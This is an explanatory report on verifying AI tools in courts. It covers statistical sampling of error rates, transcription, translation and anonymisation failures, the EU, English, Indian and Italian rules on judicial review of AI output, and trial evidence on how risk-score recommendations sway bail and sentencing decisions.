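Let p be the share of all notices that are wrong. The chance that one random notice is right is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%. When a sample of 300 contains no errors, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because any higher rate would produce such a sample even less often.

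The bound for any sample is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Random checks, all clean | Error rate still possible | Possible errors in 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound on the error rate depends on the number of documents checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. Checking 300 notices gives about the same bound for a set of 100,000 as for a set of 10,000. If one of the 300 is wrong, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

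This assumes that the checker spots every error in the sample. If checkers catch only 80% of errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.25% after they find no errors in 300 notices. The sample must also be random, which rules out a batch chosen by the vendor or the first 300 notices from a single day. The result holds only for the version of the software that produced the sample.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the harm. A thousand notices with the wrong courtroom number would cause a lot of irritation and some missed hearings. The same error rate would be intolerable for anonymisation. *DeepTextAnonymisation Poster* (2024), from a German project to automate anonymisation, estimates that the country's courts issue 1.5 million verdicts a year, so an error rate of 1% could mean 15,000 leaks. To show that there are no more than 150 leaks a year, a court system would need to check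 about 30,000 verdicts and find no leaks. According to the poster, only full automation can cope with all those verdicts. That may be right given the volume, but courts could still have a person read the judgments in which a leak would do most damage, such as those about children or sexual offences, and sample the rest.

### Error rates in transcription

The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) tested software on audio from police body-worn cameras, with noise and people talking over each other. Against a correct transcript of 484 words, the software got 84 words wrong, added 27 and missed 46, for a total of 157 errors and a word error rate of 32%. The sample covers only a few minutes of speech,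 but it gives an idea of how inaccurate transcripts of bad audio can be.

Ireland's Courts Service tested an AI transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country, and checkers found 585 errors in more than 30,000 words, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). The service gave the error rate as 2.2%, though 585 in 30,000 is just under 2%. Either rate is good, but a five-hour sitting at 120 words a minute produces 36,000 words, and 2.2% of those is nearly 800 errors. The Courts Service plans to use the transcripts to find passages in the recordings and tells users to check them against the audio, which suits a tool of this accuracy.

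In *Employing AI for Better Access to Justice*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition on more than 12 hours of audio from two UK Supreme Court cases. A general-purpose Amazon tool had an error rate of 8.7% in one case and 16.2% in the other, so the average of a little over 12% is not close to either. After the researchers adapted the tool using judgments and corrected transcripts, the rates fell only slightly, to 7.9% and 15.5%.

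The overall rate also doesn't show which words are wrong. The general tool kept turning "inherent vice", a legal term for goods' tendency to spoil by themselves, into "in your advice". It got forms of address such as "Lady Hale" right only about two-thirds of the time. Adapting the tool and adding a list of legal phrases raised that share to 84%, a much larger gain than the overall rate suggests. A court that looked only at the overall rate might decide the adaptation was not worth paying for.

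### What an average hides

Suppose a court translates 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are in a minority language. The tool gets 15% of those wrong, but only 0.1% of the others. That makes 300 errors in the minority language and 98 elsewhere, an overall error rate of 0.4%. About three in ten random samples of 300 documents would contain no errors, and the court could then certify the tool in good faith. But a typical sample would include only six documents in the minority language, and finding no errors in six documents is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

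A court can fix this by drawing a separate sample for each group, but that takes more time. According to ETV Bharat, Kant said that India's Supreme Court had published more than 83,000 AI-assisted translations in 18 languages by 2025. Checking 300 translations in each language would mean 5,400 checks. At half an hour each, they would take 2,700 hours, compared with 150 hours for a single sample of 300. A court without the time for this could at least check more translations in the languages with the least training data.

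Mizo, a language of north-east India, is a likely candidate. In *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026) trained an existing translation model on 13,168 pairs of sentences from court judgments and their professional translations. On 1,000 test pairs, the model scored 27.47 on BLEU, about seven points higher than before the training. BLEU measures how far the wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It does not measure errors, and a good translation can use different words, so a court cannot use the score to work out how many translated judgments would mislead their readers.

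Another of their findings, which is easier to interpret, is that the model used English words about three times as often as human translators did. The translators kept most official and legal terms in English but usually put actions, situations and results into Mizo. Somebody who reads only Mizo could well get stuck on the model's English words, while a bilingual checker would understand them and might not notice the problem.

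When a court tests speech recognition software, accent is the obvious way to group speakers. A University of York study of police interview recordings found that software made more errors, and more serious ones, with speakers who had non-standard accents. The Irish test found poor audio a far bigger obstacle than regional accents. These results can both be true, and a court still needs to measure errors by accent because software with a low average error rate may still transcribe a particular witness badly.

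Courts could also use simple automatic signs of poor sound quality, such as background noise or little detectable speech, to decide which hearings need a closer check. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared the transcripts of 600 recordings, selected from different groups, with human versions, and used these signs to predict which transcripts would be worse.

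The type of case matters when checking a listing tool. Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* warns that a biased listing tool can delay urgent relief. If urgent applications are one case in 200, a tool could put them all at the bottom of the list and still place 99.5% of cases correctly.

The measured accuracy of an anonymisation tool depends on whether one counts names or judgments. The software company Netcompany claims 91% accuracy for a tool that finds sensitive personal data in court documents. If that means the tool finds 91 of every 100 items, and its misses are independent, it would find every item in only 39% of judgments that contain ten. Netcompany's process has a case officer check each document, which would be necessary at that error rate.

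Removing every name may not be enough to prevent identification. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a test of whether language models could identify people in anonymised Swiss court decisions. The risk was low for well-anonymised cases, but the researchers expected that it might grow. Judgments stay online for decades, so a sample that passes an audit this year may fail one that uses the models available in five years.

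### Registers, audits and incident reports

India's draft requires each court to keep a register of the tools it has in use. Each entry records the tool's approved purpose, supplier, conditions of approval, and past assessments, audits and incidents. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* points out that suppliers often update commercial models without public notice, so approving a tool once is not enough. It says the register records version updates, but the draft's list of entries does not mention them. The approving body can add particulars to the list, and it should start with the version number, because without it nobody can tell whether last year's test covered the software now running.

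The draft requires an audit of every tool at least once a year. If an update broke the notice software the day after an audit, most of a year's notices could go out before the next audit. A small monthly sample would find a serious fault much sooner. Checking 25 random notices a month would mean checking 300 a year. If an update made one notice in ten wrong, the next monthly sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one bad notice.

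The court must audit the tools in-house, so that source code and data do not leave it. This protects confidential information, but the AI Secretariat would be auditing tools it had itself certified as reliable. An outsider could help without seeing any code, since a sampling check needs only the outputs and the documents they were based on. Under the draft, outsiders would see only the annual summary of audit results that each High Court must publish.

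Incident reports are meant to catch problems between audits. An officer who supervises a tool must immediately report any malfunction, error or bias with potential legal consequences. The Secretariat records the incident, takes remedial measures and tells the other High Courts what it has learned. Near misses also count as incidents because the definition includes a substantial risk of harm.

But somebody has to notice the error first, and class-based verification removes the person most likely to do so. When no officer reads the notices, the court depends on complaints from recipients, and a homeowner whose notice went to the wrong house won't know to complain until the bailiffs arrive. If the incident database is empty, the tool may be working well or nobody may be checking its output, and the court can find out which by reviewing a random sample.

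### From a wrong label to a judgment

An Indiana appeal court received a flawed trial transcript in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) quotes the court's opinion in *Williams v. State*, which lists typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. The transcript also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge, and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. The errors made the appeal harder to review but did not substantially impede it. The judges thought the transcript might have been prepared partly with generative AI. Indiana's rules already require the court reporter to certify that a transcript is correct, much as India's draft would require of its officers, but the requirement did not prevent these errors.

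In the dispute between the builder and the homeowner, a similar error could decide the case. Suppose the builder tells the court, "We agreed on £40,000," and the software attributes the words to the homeowner, whose defence is that they agreed on less. Every word is correct, so the word error rate is zero. An officer who compares only the words with the recording would certify the transcript. Three weeks later the judge, who took no notes, searches the transcript for "agreed", finds the line and writes that the homeowner admitted the price. The homeowner's lawyer may well notice on reading the judgment, but by then the only remedy may be an appeal.

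An appeal over a disputed transcript will depend on whether the recording still exists. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society of England and Wales has asked for courts to keep the audio so that people can check transcripts against it. Without a reliable record, the case may have to be tried again. In a North Carolina case described by the ABA Journal, recording equipment failed, the transcript lacked crucial parts of the victim's testimony, and the appeal court ordered a new trial.

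Playing back ten seconds of audio before the judgment would have revealed the wrong label. A judge can't check every line this way, but could do so whenever a finding depends on a person's exact words, especially an admission, and whenever the audio is poor or two people speak at once.

The draft lets the authorities shorten the interval between audits of a tool as a whole but does not say when they should. A software update is an obvious reason to do so, as is the tool's first use in a new language, court or type of case. A change in how people use the output is just as important. If Irish judges began to quote from transcripts that the Courts Service meant only as a search aid, 2.2% would no longer be a comfortable error rate. When a sample contains an error, the court should draw another from the same language or type of case and suspend the class certificate until it knows how far the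 problem extends.

A court can realistically suspend a tool only if it can manage without it. The draft requires each High Court to have a fall-back plan for doing the work by hand or by other means, and to test it periodically. If a tool fails, the Secretariat must start the plan and notify the AI committee within 24 hours. The tests could also show how often the software and staff reach different results. For one day, staff would check new filings by hand while the software checked the same filings in the background, and someone would compare the results that evening.

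## What rules require of judges when AI affects a judgment

A court can learn how often its software fails by checking a random sample of 300 notices, but this won't show a homeowner whether the judge checked the draft that ordered payment of £40,000 for a leaking roof. Rules for tools that affect judgments therefore focus on the people who handle each case, but they differ on who is bound. The EU AI Act places most duties on the company that makes the tool and some on the court that uses it. In England and Wales, the individual judge is responsible. India's draft regulations divide responsibility among judges, court officers and approving bodies, and ban a few uses.

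### What the EU requires the maker to build

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A judge with a full caseload who signs a draft without opening the file arguably fits that definition. If so, providers must plan for such judges, and telling them in the manual to read everything may not be enough.

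The provider can build a safeguard into the software, such as a draft that stays locked until the judge has opened every case it cites. It can also specify a safeguard for the court to carry out, such as a rule that the judge notes a provisional decision before seeing the draft. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

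- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene while it is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list suits some tools better than others. A stop button matters for software like the Texas system, which kept approving filings all weekend. It matters less for a drafting assistant, which stops when the judge closes the window. The judge can easily reverse the assistant's output before signing the judgment, but reversing it afterward will usually take an appeal.

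Article 14 requires the system to let a judge review and override a draft, but a judge who never overrides a draft, or never reads one, does not breach the article.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because it concerns a state of mind. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how anyone could enforce it. An inspector could confirm that a provider's software displays a warning whenever a judge opens a draft, but not that the warning makes the judge more alert after hundreds of viewings. The paper also finds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a court, much of the context is caseload, which providers do not control.

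The same duty does not cover anchoring. The judge who rejected the suggested £30,000 for the roof but still awarded too much because of it did not over-rely on the tool in any ordinary sense.

EU legislators were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. Article 14 forbids any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration and border work. No similar requirement applies to a draft judgment.

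Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A drafting tool with a warning, a manual and an off switch would do well on a checklist but might do badly in an experiment that gave judges drafts containing errors. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has written a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14 alone, so at least one national authority sees that the article needs explaining.

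### What the EU requires of the court

A court that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists its duties. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Judges have the authority, since they can reject any draft. The support requirement is vaguer. It could include time, but the article does not mention it, so a court that left its judges under an hour for each ruling could still claim to comply.

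The court must also take measures to ensure that judges use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions require the judge to open each cited case before signing, the court has a legal duty to try to ensure that judges do so. Article 26 adds little if the instructions only require the judge to "review the output". A private company may therefore write the most detailed rule on how a judge checks a draft, and it has a commercial reason to keep the rule light, because a demanding manual makes the product look slower than its rivals. Article 26 leaves the court free to organise its own resources when it carries out these measures, and national law can require more.

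Several of the court's other duties would affect the roof dispute directly. The court must ensure that any input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a clerk uploads the builder's claim and the homeowner's first defence but forgets the amended one, the draft will miss an argument. The court must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that even correct use may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. It must immediately report serious incidents, including breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

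Courts must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. The article also requires a period that suits the system's purpose. Because an appeal can easily take longer than six months, courts should keep the logs of a tool that drafts judgments at least until the time for an appeal has passed.

Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. A court must describe in the assessment how it will implement human oversight, and it must report the results to the national market surveillance authority. This comes closer than anything in Article 26 to making a court explain how its judges will check a draft. However, the explanation need only follow the provider's instructions, so it could lack detail if the instructions do.

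A separate rule on training already applies, and it covers low-risk tools as well. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it now requires them to take measures that help staff develop that knowledge. A court could comply by offering a course, even if few of its judges attend.

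### When the EU duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to court tools on 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, the amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The Omnibus also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, but that date should not apply to a tool that helps judges.

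According to the same text, the grace period for older systems depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If a company sells the first unit of a drafting assistant in November 2027, a court that buys the same unchanged product in 2029 still benefits from the grace period. The duties then apply only from 2 August 2030, the final date for systems intended for public authorities. A product intended only for private arbitrators has no final date and can stay outside the duties as long as its design does not change significantly.

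Companies therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. A court that wants the safeguards sooner can require them in the contract.

### England and Wales: every output, one judge

In England and Wales, which are outside the EU, a position statement issued on 9 October 2026 says the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judge remains fully accountable, and no tool may determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion, Legal Cheek reports.

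This is very demanding if taken literally. A five-hour hearing about the roof produces a transcript of around 36,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes nearly two and a half hours, and checking it against the recording takes another five hours. The judge would then have to verify a summary, a chronology and a draft.

No court could work like that, so much depends on what "used" means. A sensible reading is that the judge must verify whatever the judgment relies on. For the transcript, that might be the six or seven lines where somebody agreed to a price. But a judge who reads a summary, forms a view from it and never quotes it might honestly believe that the judgment did not use it.

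The rule also requires the judge to do the checking. If a judicial assistant confirms that all the authorities cited in a draft exist, a judge who only approves the draft has not verified it. Judges have always relied on this kind of help, and it would be odd if the statement ended the practice. The danger is that the judge and the assistant each assume the other has checked, especially if the assistant also used AI to prepare the draft.

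The statement is mainly about governance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addresses it to senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and the adoption of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) lists five core principles, the first of which ties AI to the integrity of the justice system and the rule of law. All oversight of the development, testing and use of AI tools goes through one steering group, which also deals with concerns that others escalate.

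The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2025 guidance for individual judges describes the main risks of AI and offers "some suggestions" for reducing them. According to the judiciary's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the guidance now says more about biased training data and invented information, and newly advises judges to report a data incident if private material is entered into a public chatbot. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* reports that Sir Colin Birss stressed judges' personal responsibility for whatever they produce in their own name. This responsibility gives judges a good reason to check AI output, but it doesn't help them decide how much checking is enough.

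In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg reports Birss's account of how he uses a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot. After he finishes writing a judgment, he asks the software to find internal inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with the results, but he has clarified some wording because of them. This kind of review is easy to do well because Birss wrote the text and finished his reasoning before the software saw it. He can therefore tell at once whether a suggestion is right. A judge who starts with a draft that the software wrote lacks these advantages but has the same duty to review, verify and approve.

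### India: a duty to verify, and a power to skip it

Several regulations in India's draft, attached to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), protect the judge's authority. Regulation 4 makes AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment and leaves questions of law, fact and justice to judicial officers alone. Regulation 12 matches safeguards to risk, and requires the court to have a human in the loop and independent oversight where a use poses a higher risk to liberty, a legal right or the integrity of a judgment. Regulation 40 leaves the officer who supervises a tool full discretion to accept, change or reject its output.

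Regulation 20 is the firmest of the draft regulations. Nobody may reach a judgment, order or finding based solely on AI output, and no AI system may adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, which the draft defines as requiring verification as well as review. Any output on an adjudicative or sentencing question is only advice, and a judge must evaluate it independently. A Chief Justice can relax most of the regulations for a particular court or tool, but cannot relax Regulation 20.

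Regulation 8(3) is less firm because it lets an officer waive verification by recording reasons. The next clause, on class-based verification, expressly applies only to administrative tools, which suggests that the waiver also covers tools that affect judgments.

How far the waiver reaches depends on how it fits with the other regulations, which the draft does not explain. The table gives the most natural reading for the roof dispute.

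| AI output | Could an officer waive verification? |
|---|---|
| Hearing notice | Yes, and a certified tool would need no waiver |
| Transcript of the hearing | Probably not, because an officer must certify its accuracy |
| Translated witness statement | Probably not, because a person must verify it against the original |
| Summary of the file | Unclear |
| Research memo with precedents | Unclear |
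| Proposed finding or award | No, because regulation 20 requires a human in the loop |

The two unclear cases matter most. Regulation 19 permits AI for research and summaries only with verification, but regulation 8(3) allows an exception. An officer in a hurry or a party who complained afterwards could rely on either provision.

Suppose a judge receives a memo that cites two precedents for the claim that the homeowner's letter restarted the limitation period. The hearing starts in ten minutes, so the judge waives verification and records the lack of time as the reason. The judge then evaluates the argument independently, as regulation 20 requires, and finds it convincing. But the argument might well be sound even if neither precedent exists, so the judge would have to look the cases up to discover that they were invented.

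A recorded reason might not protect the judge either. According to Mondaq, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the Andhra Pradesh case about invented precedents, the Supreme Court considered reliance on them "misconduct". The draft would also let a judge skip a check, but officers would remain accountable under regulation 8 whatever the AI did.

The waiver has some merit. Busy officers will quietly ignore a duty to verify everything, whereas a written reason at least leaves a record. Some outputs, such as suggested headings for an order, hardly need checking. But the draft doesn't specify who reads the reasons, and the register of AI tools has no entry for them. Officers could soon be giving "urgent hearing" as a stock reason. The final regulations could bar waivers for any output that a judge cites or relies on in an order, and could require courts to report all other waivers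 to the AI Secretariat, so that a sudden rise at one court would be easy to spot.

### Bans on tools and bans on delegation

A ban on a tool is easier to enforce than a duty to review, because an inspector only has to find out whether the court uses the tool, rather than what each judge does in each case.

India's proposed ban on risk scoring is the clearest example. It expressly covers bail decisions and the credibility of parties and witnesses. Regulation 20 separately forbids AI that predicts or profiles people's future conduct, and regulation 16 rules out software that predicts who will win a case.

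The ban applies to "court processes", so it may not cover a case in which the police score a suspect with their own software and a prosecutor repeats the result when opposing bail. A court would have to decide, but the draft's wide definition of a court process, which includes handling evidence, suggests that the ban would apply.

Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts of England and Wales, took a milder position. He warned that predictive tools carry too much potential for bias and should not replace human judgment, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026). A judge could follow that advice by looking at a score and then deciding independently. India's draft would not let the judge see the score at all, which removes any risk of anchoring. But the judge would still have to estimate whether the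 defendant will come back to court, and that estimate would be unrecorded, so researchers could not test it against thousands of past cases as they could a tool's.

Another of India's prohibitions could ban much more than its drafters seem to have intended. Regulation 20 forbids any "opaque, or unexplainable" AI system in a court process that may materially affect somebody's rights. Language models are opaque by most standards, and Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* describes their internal reasoning that way. A strict reading would ban them from the legal research that regulation 19 allows. The draft's definition of explainability might still permit them, since it requires only an understandable account of how the system reached its output. But this is a weak safeguard, because a language model can readily write a plausible account that may not match how it produced the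 answer.

Bans on drafting with AI are hard to apply because drafting overlaps with editing. Deccan Herald reports that the Gujarat High Court's policy prohibits using AI to draft orders or for sentencing but permits "support in drafting". A judge who asks AI for a paragraph rejecting a defence might or might not be complying with that policy. The newspaper also warns that using a language model merely to improve tone can change a judgment's meaning. According to Mondaq, the Kerala High Court has a simpler rule that bans any use of generative AI in drafting judgments.

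India's draft lists using AI to draft judgments as neither permitted nor prohibited, so a court would need specific approval with written reasons. If the draft came into force in Gujarat or Kerala, its presumption in favour of AI might oblige the courts there to justify their bans.

Italy allows judges to use AI as long as they make the judicial decisions themselves. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. Until the AI Act applies in full, the Ministry of Justice authorises the use of AI systems in the ordinary courts.

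California's SB 574 is narrower and would regulate arbitrators and lawyers, but not judges. The version that the state Senate passed in January 2026 would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI and require lawyers to check AI-generated material before filing it. The bill still needed approval from the Assembly and the governor to become law.

A ban on delegation is harder to enforce than a ban on a tool. A judge who signs a draft unread has delegated the decision, while one who reads it carefully and agrees with every word has not, yet the resulting judgments are identical. Without evidence of what the judge did, Italy's rule depends on the judge's honesty as much as the English duty to review does.

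### How far rules can prescribe a judge's method

India's Chief Justice told a conference in Samarkand in October 2026 that AI can never replace judicial acumen, ETV Bharat reports. All the rules above reflect that idea in some form. The main objection to them is that they establish who makes the final decision but not what that person should do before making it. Deccan Herald makes this criticism of the Gujarat policy, praising its aims but finding it too general to put into practice.

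Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act and India's draft cover the reviewer's authority, information and skill reasonably well, but none of them specifies how much time a reviewer needs or what examining a draft judgment should involve.

Defenders of general wording reply that judges must be free to reach decisions in their own way. Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, records that when a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards for AI in the courts, the minister replied that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies. Article 74 of the AI Act similarly provides that market supervision must not affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with their judicial work. An inspector can therefore examine a drafting tool and its manual but probably not a judge's handling of a particular draft. California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts,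 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy for staff and for judges' non-judicial tasks (Rule 10.430), but it gives judges only an advisory standard for deciding cases.

This reply is strong when a minister, a regulator or a software company wants to write the rule, but weaker when judges write rules for themselves, as they have in England and Wales and in California. Even then, a trial judge may need some protection from senior colleagues. If a chief justice could see how many minutes each judge had spent on each draft, the figures might affect promotions or be used to pressure an unpopular judge.

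Independence also protects some parts of a judge's work more than others. Courts already require judges to hear both sides and give reasons, and few people see that as interference. A rule that a judge must open every authority before citing it, or replay the recording before relying on an admission, still leaves the judge free to decide who wins. A rule on how much weight to give a risk score would come much closer to telling the judge what to decide.

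No single method would suit every output, since a false citation, an incomplete summary and a mislabelled speaker need different checks. The existing texts are most precise when they deal with one kind of output at a time. India's draft has an officer certify each transcript, and the English guidance tells judges who use a summary to read the underlying documents. A rule for draft judgments could be just as specific, for example by requiring the judge to write down the result before opening the draft and to look up each cited case before signing. Judges Jessner, Rodriguez and Patterson already decide before they let AI draft the reasons, so at least the first step is practical in a working court.

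## How judges respond to risk scores

A judge who decides a case before opening an AI draft keeps the draft from swaying the decision. This precaution matters only if software sways judges. The best evidence on that comes from risk scores, because American courts have used them for more than 20 years and researchers can check afterwards which defendants missed a court date or committed a new crime.

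### What would show automation bias

Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for a defendant who would have come back to court without it, and the judge orders cash bail. This mistake is automation bias only if the judge would not have ordered cash bail without the tool's recommendation.

Researchers can test how a risk tool's advice affects judges by showing it in a random half of cases and withholding it in the rest, since nobody can watch a judge decide the same case both with and without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial of this kind in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail (a deposit of money).

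The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history to give two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a printout. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

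Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

| Recommendation and decision | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
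| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about 70% of the cases in which they never saw it. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the PSA influenced them, because judges and the formula both respond to a long criminal record. The better measure of its influence is how much agreement differed between cases in which judges saw the PSA printout and cases in which they didn't. The difference was 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10.

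*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, 70% is how often decisions agreed with the PSA when judges did not see it.

The printout changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. Judges gave 705 signature bonds in cases with the printout and 705 in cases without it. But when the PSA recommended cash bail, judges ordered it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without it.

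A Dane County hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests how a risk score can influence a bail decision. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, and the defence asked for a second chance. Asmus, who was presiding, said it was a close call and followed the PSA risk assessment, which favoured a signature bond. Using a score to settle a close case is reasonable if the score predicts risk well, but the hearing doesn't show what Asmus would have done without it.

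### Whether the printout caused mistakes

A judge can get a bail decision wrong by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or by ordering cash bail for someone who would have appeared without it. The second mistake can't be identified in any single case, because nobody sees what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Because chance decided which cases got a printout, about the same share of people in each group would have turned up in court if released on a signature bond. Each of those people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. So if correct signature bonds fall by one percentage point, unnecessary cash bail must rise by one point.

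The changes were small in the counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data. Without the printout, 51.6% of people got a signature bond and came to court, compared with 51.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail rose by about half a point. The share who got a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. In total, errors rose by less than one point, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Judges who saw the recommendations did not become noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject.

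This doesn't prove that nobody relied on the PSA too much. On the raw counts, the change in the rate of mistakes about missed court dates has a margin of error of around seven points either way. Even if the net 5.6% of decisions that moved towards the PSA had all been mistakes, the error rate would have risen by only 5.6 points, which the trial might well have missed. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the facts of each case and call their estimates relatively precise, but the adjustment probably doesn't narrow the margin enough to settle the question.

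The final results of the whole trial support the same conclusion. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, followed defendants for two years. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and time in jail before trial did not change significantly either. But among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

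The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. If that is right, 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5 had to find money for bail because of a score that gave the judge little information about them. Griffin and colleagues report that the PSA did no harm, which is correct for the outcomes they measured.

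They also estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, crime and court attendance figures are a poor measure of over-reliance, since even a run of bad bail decisions would barely change them.

### When a recommendation matters more than the score

In Dane County, judges received the scores and the recommendation together. Evidence from two other states suggests that the recommendation has its own effect on judges' decisions.

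From July 2002, Virginia used a risk score in sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud felonies. A cutoff was set to identify the quarter with the lowest risk. If someone scored below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet of their sentencing papers recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation instead of jail or a short jail term instead of prison. The score itself was further back in the papers.

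Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same risk, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff must come from the tool's low-risk classification. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A separate tool for sex offenders raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for high scorers, and those just above its cutoff got sentences 34% longer than those just below.

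One point on a risk score is almost no evidence about a person, so these effects are large. But they don't necessarily show that judges misread the score. Virginia's legislature wanted to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, and a judge might reasonably have treated the ticked box as a statement of that policy.

Kentucky offers a cleaner test because its judges had risk scores before they had any recommendation based on them. A court officer telephoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

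Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by around 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. Some of that increase came from the law's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already been considering it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

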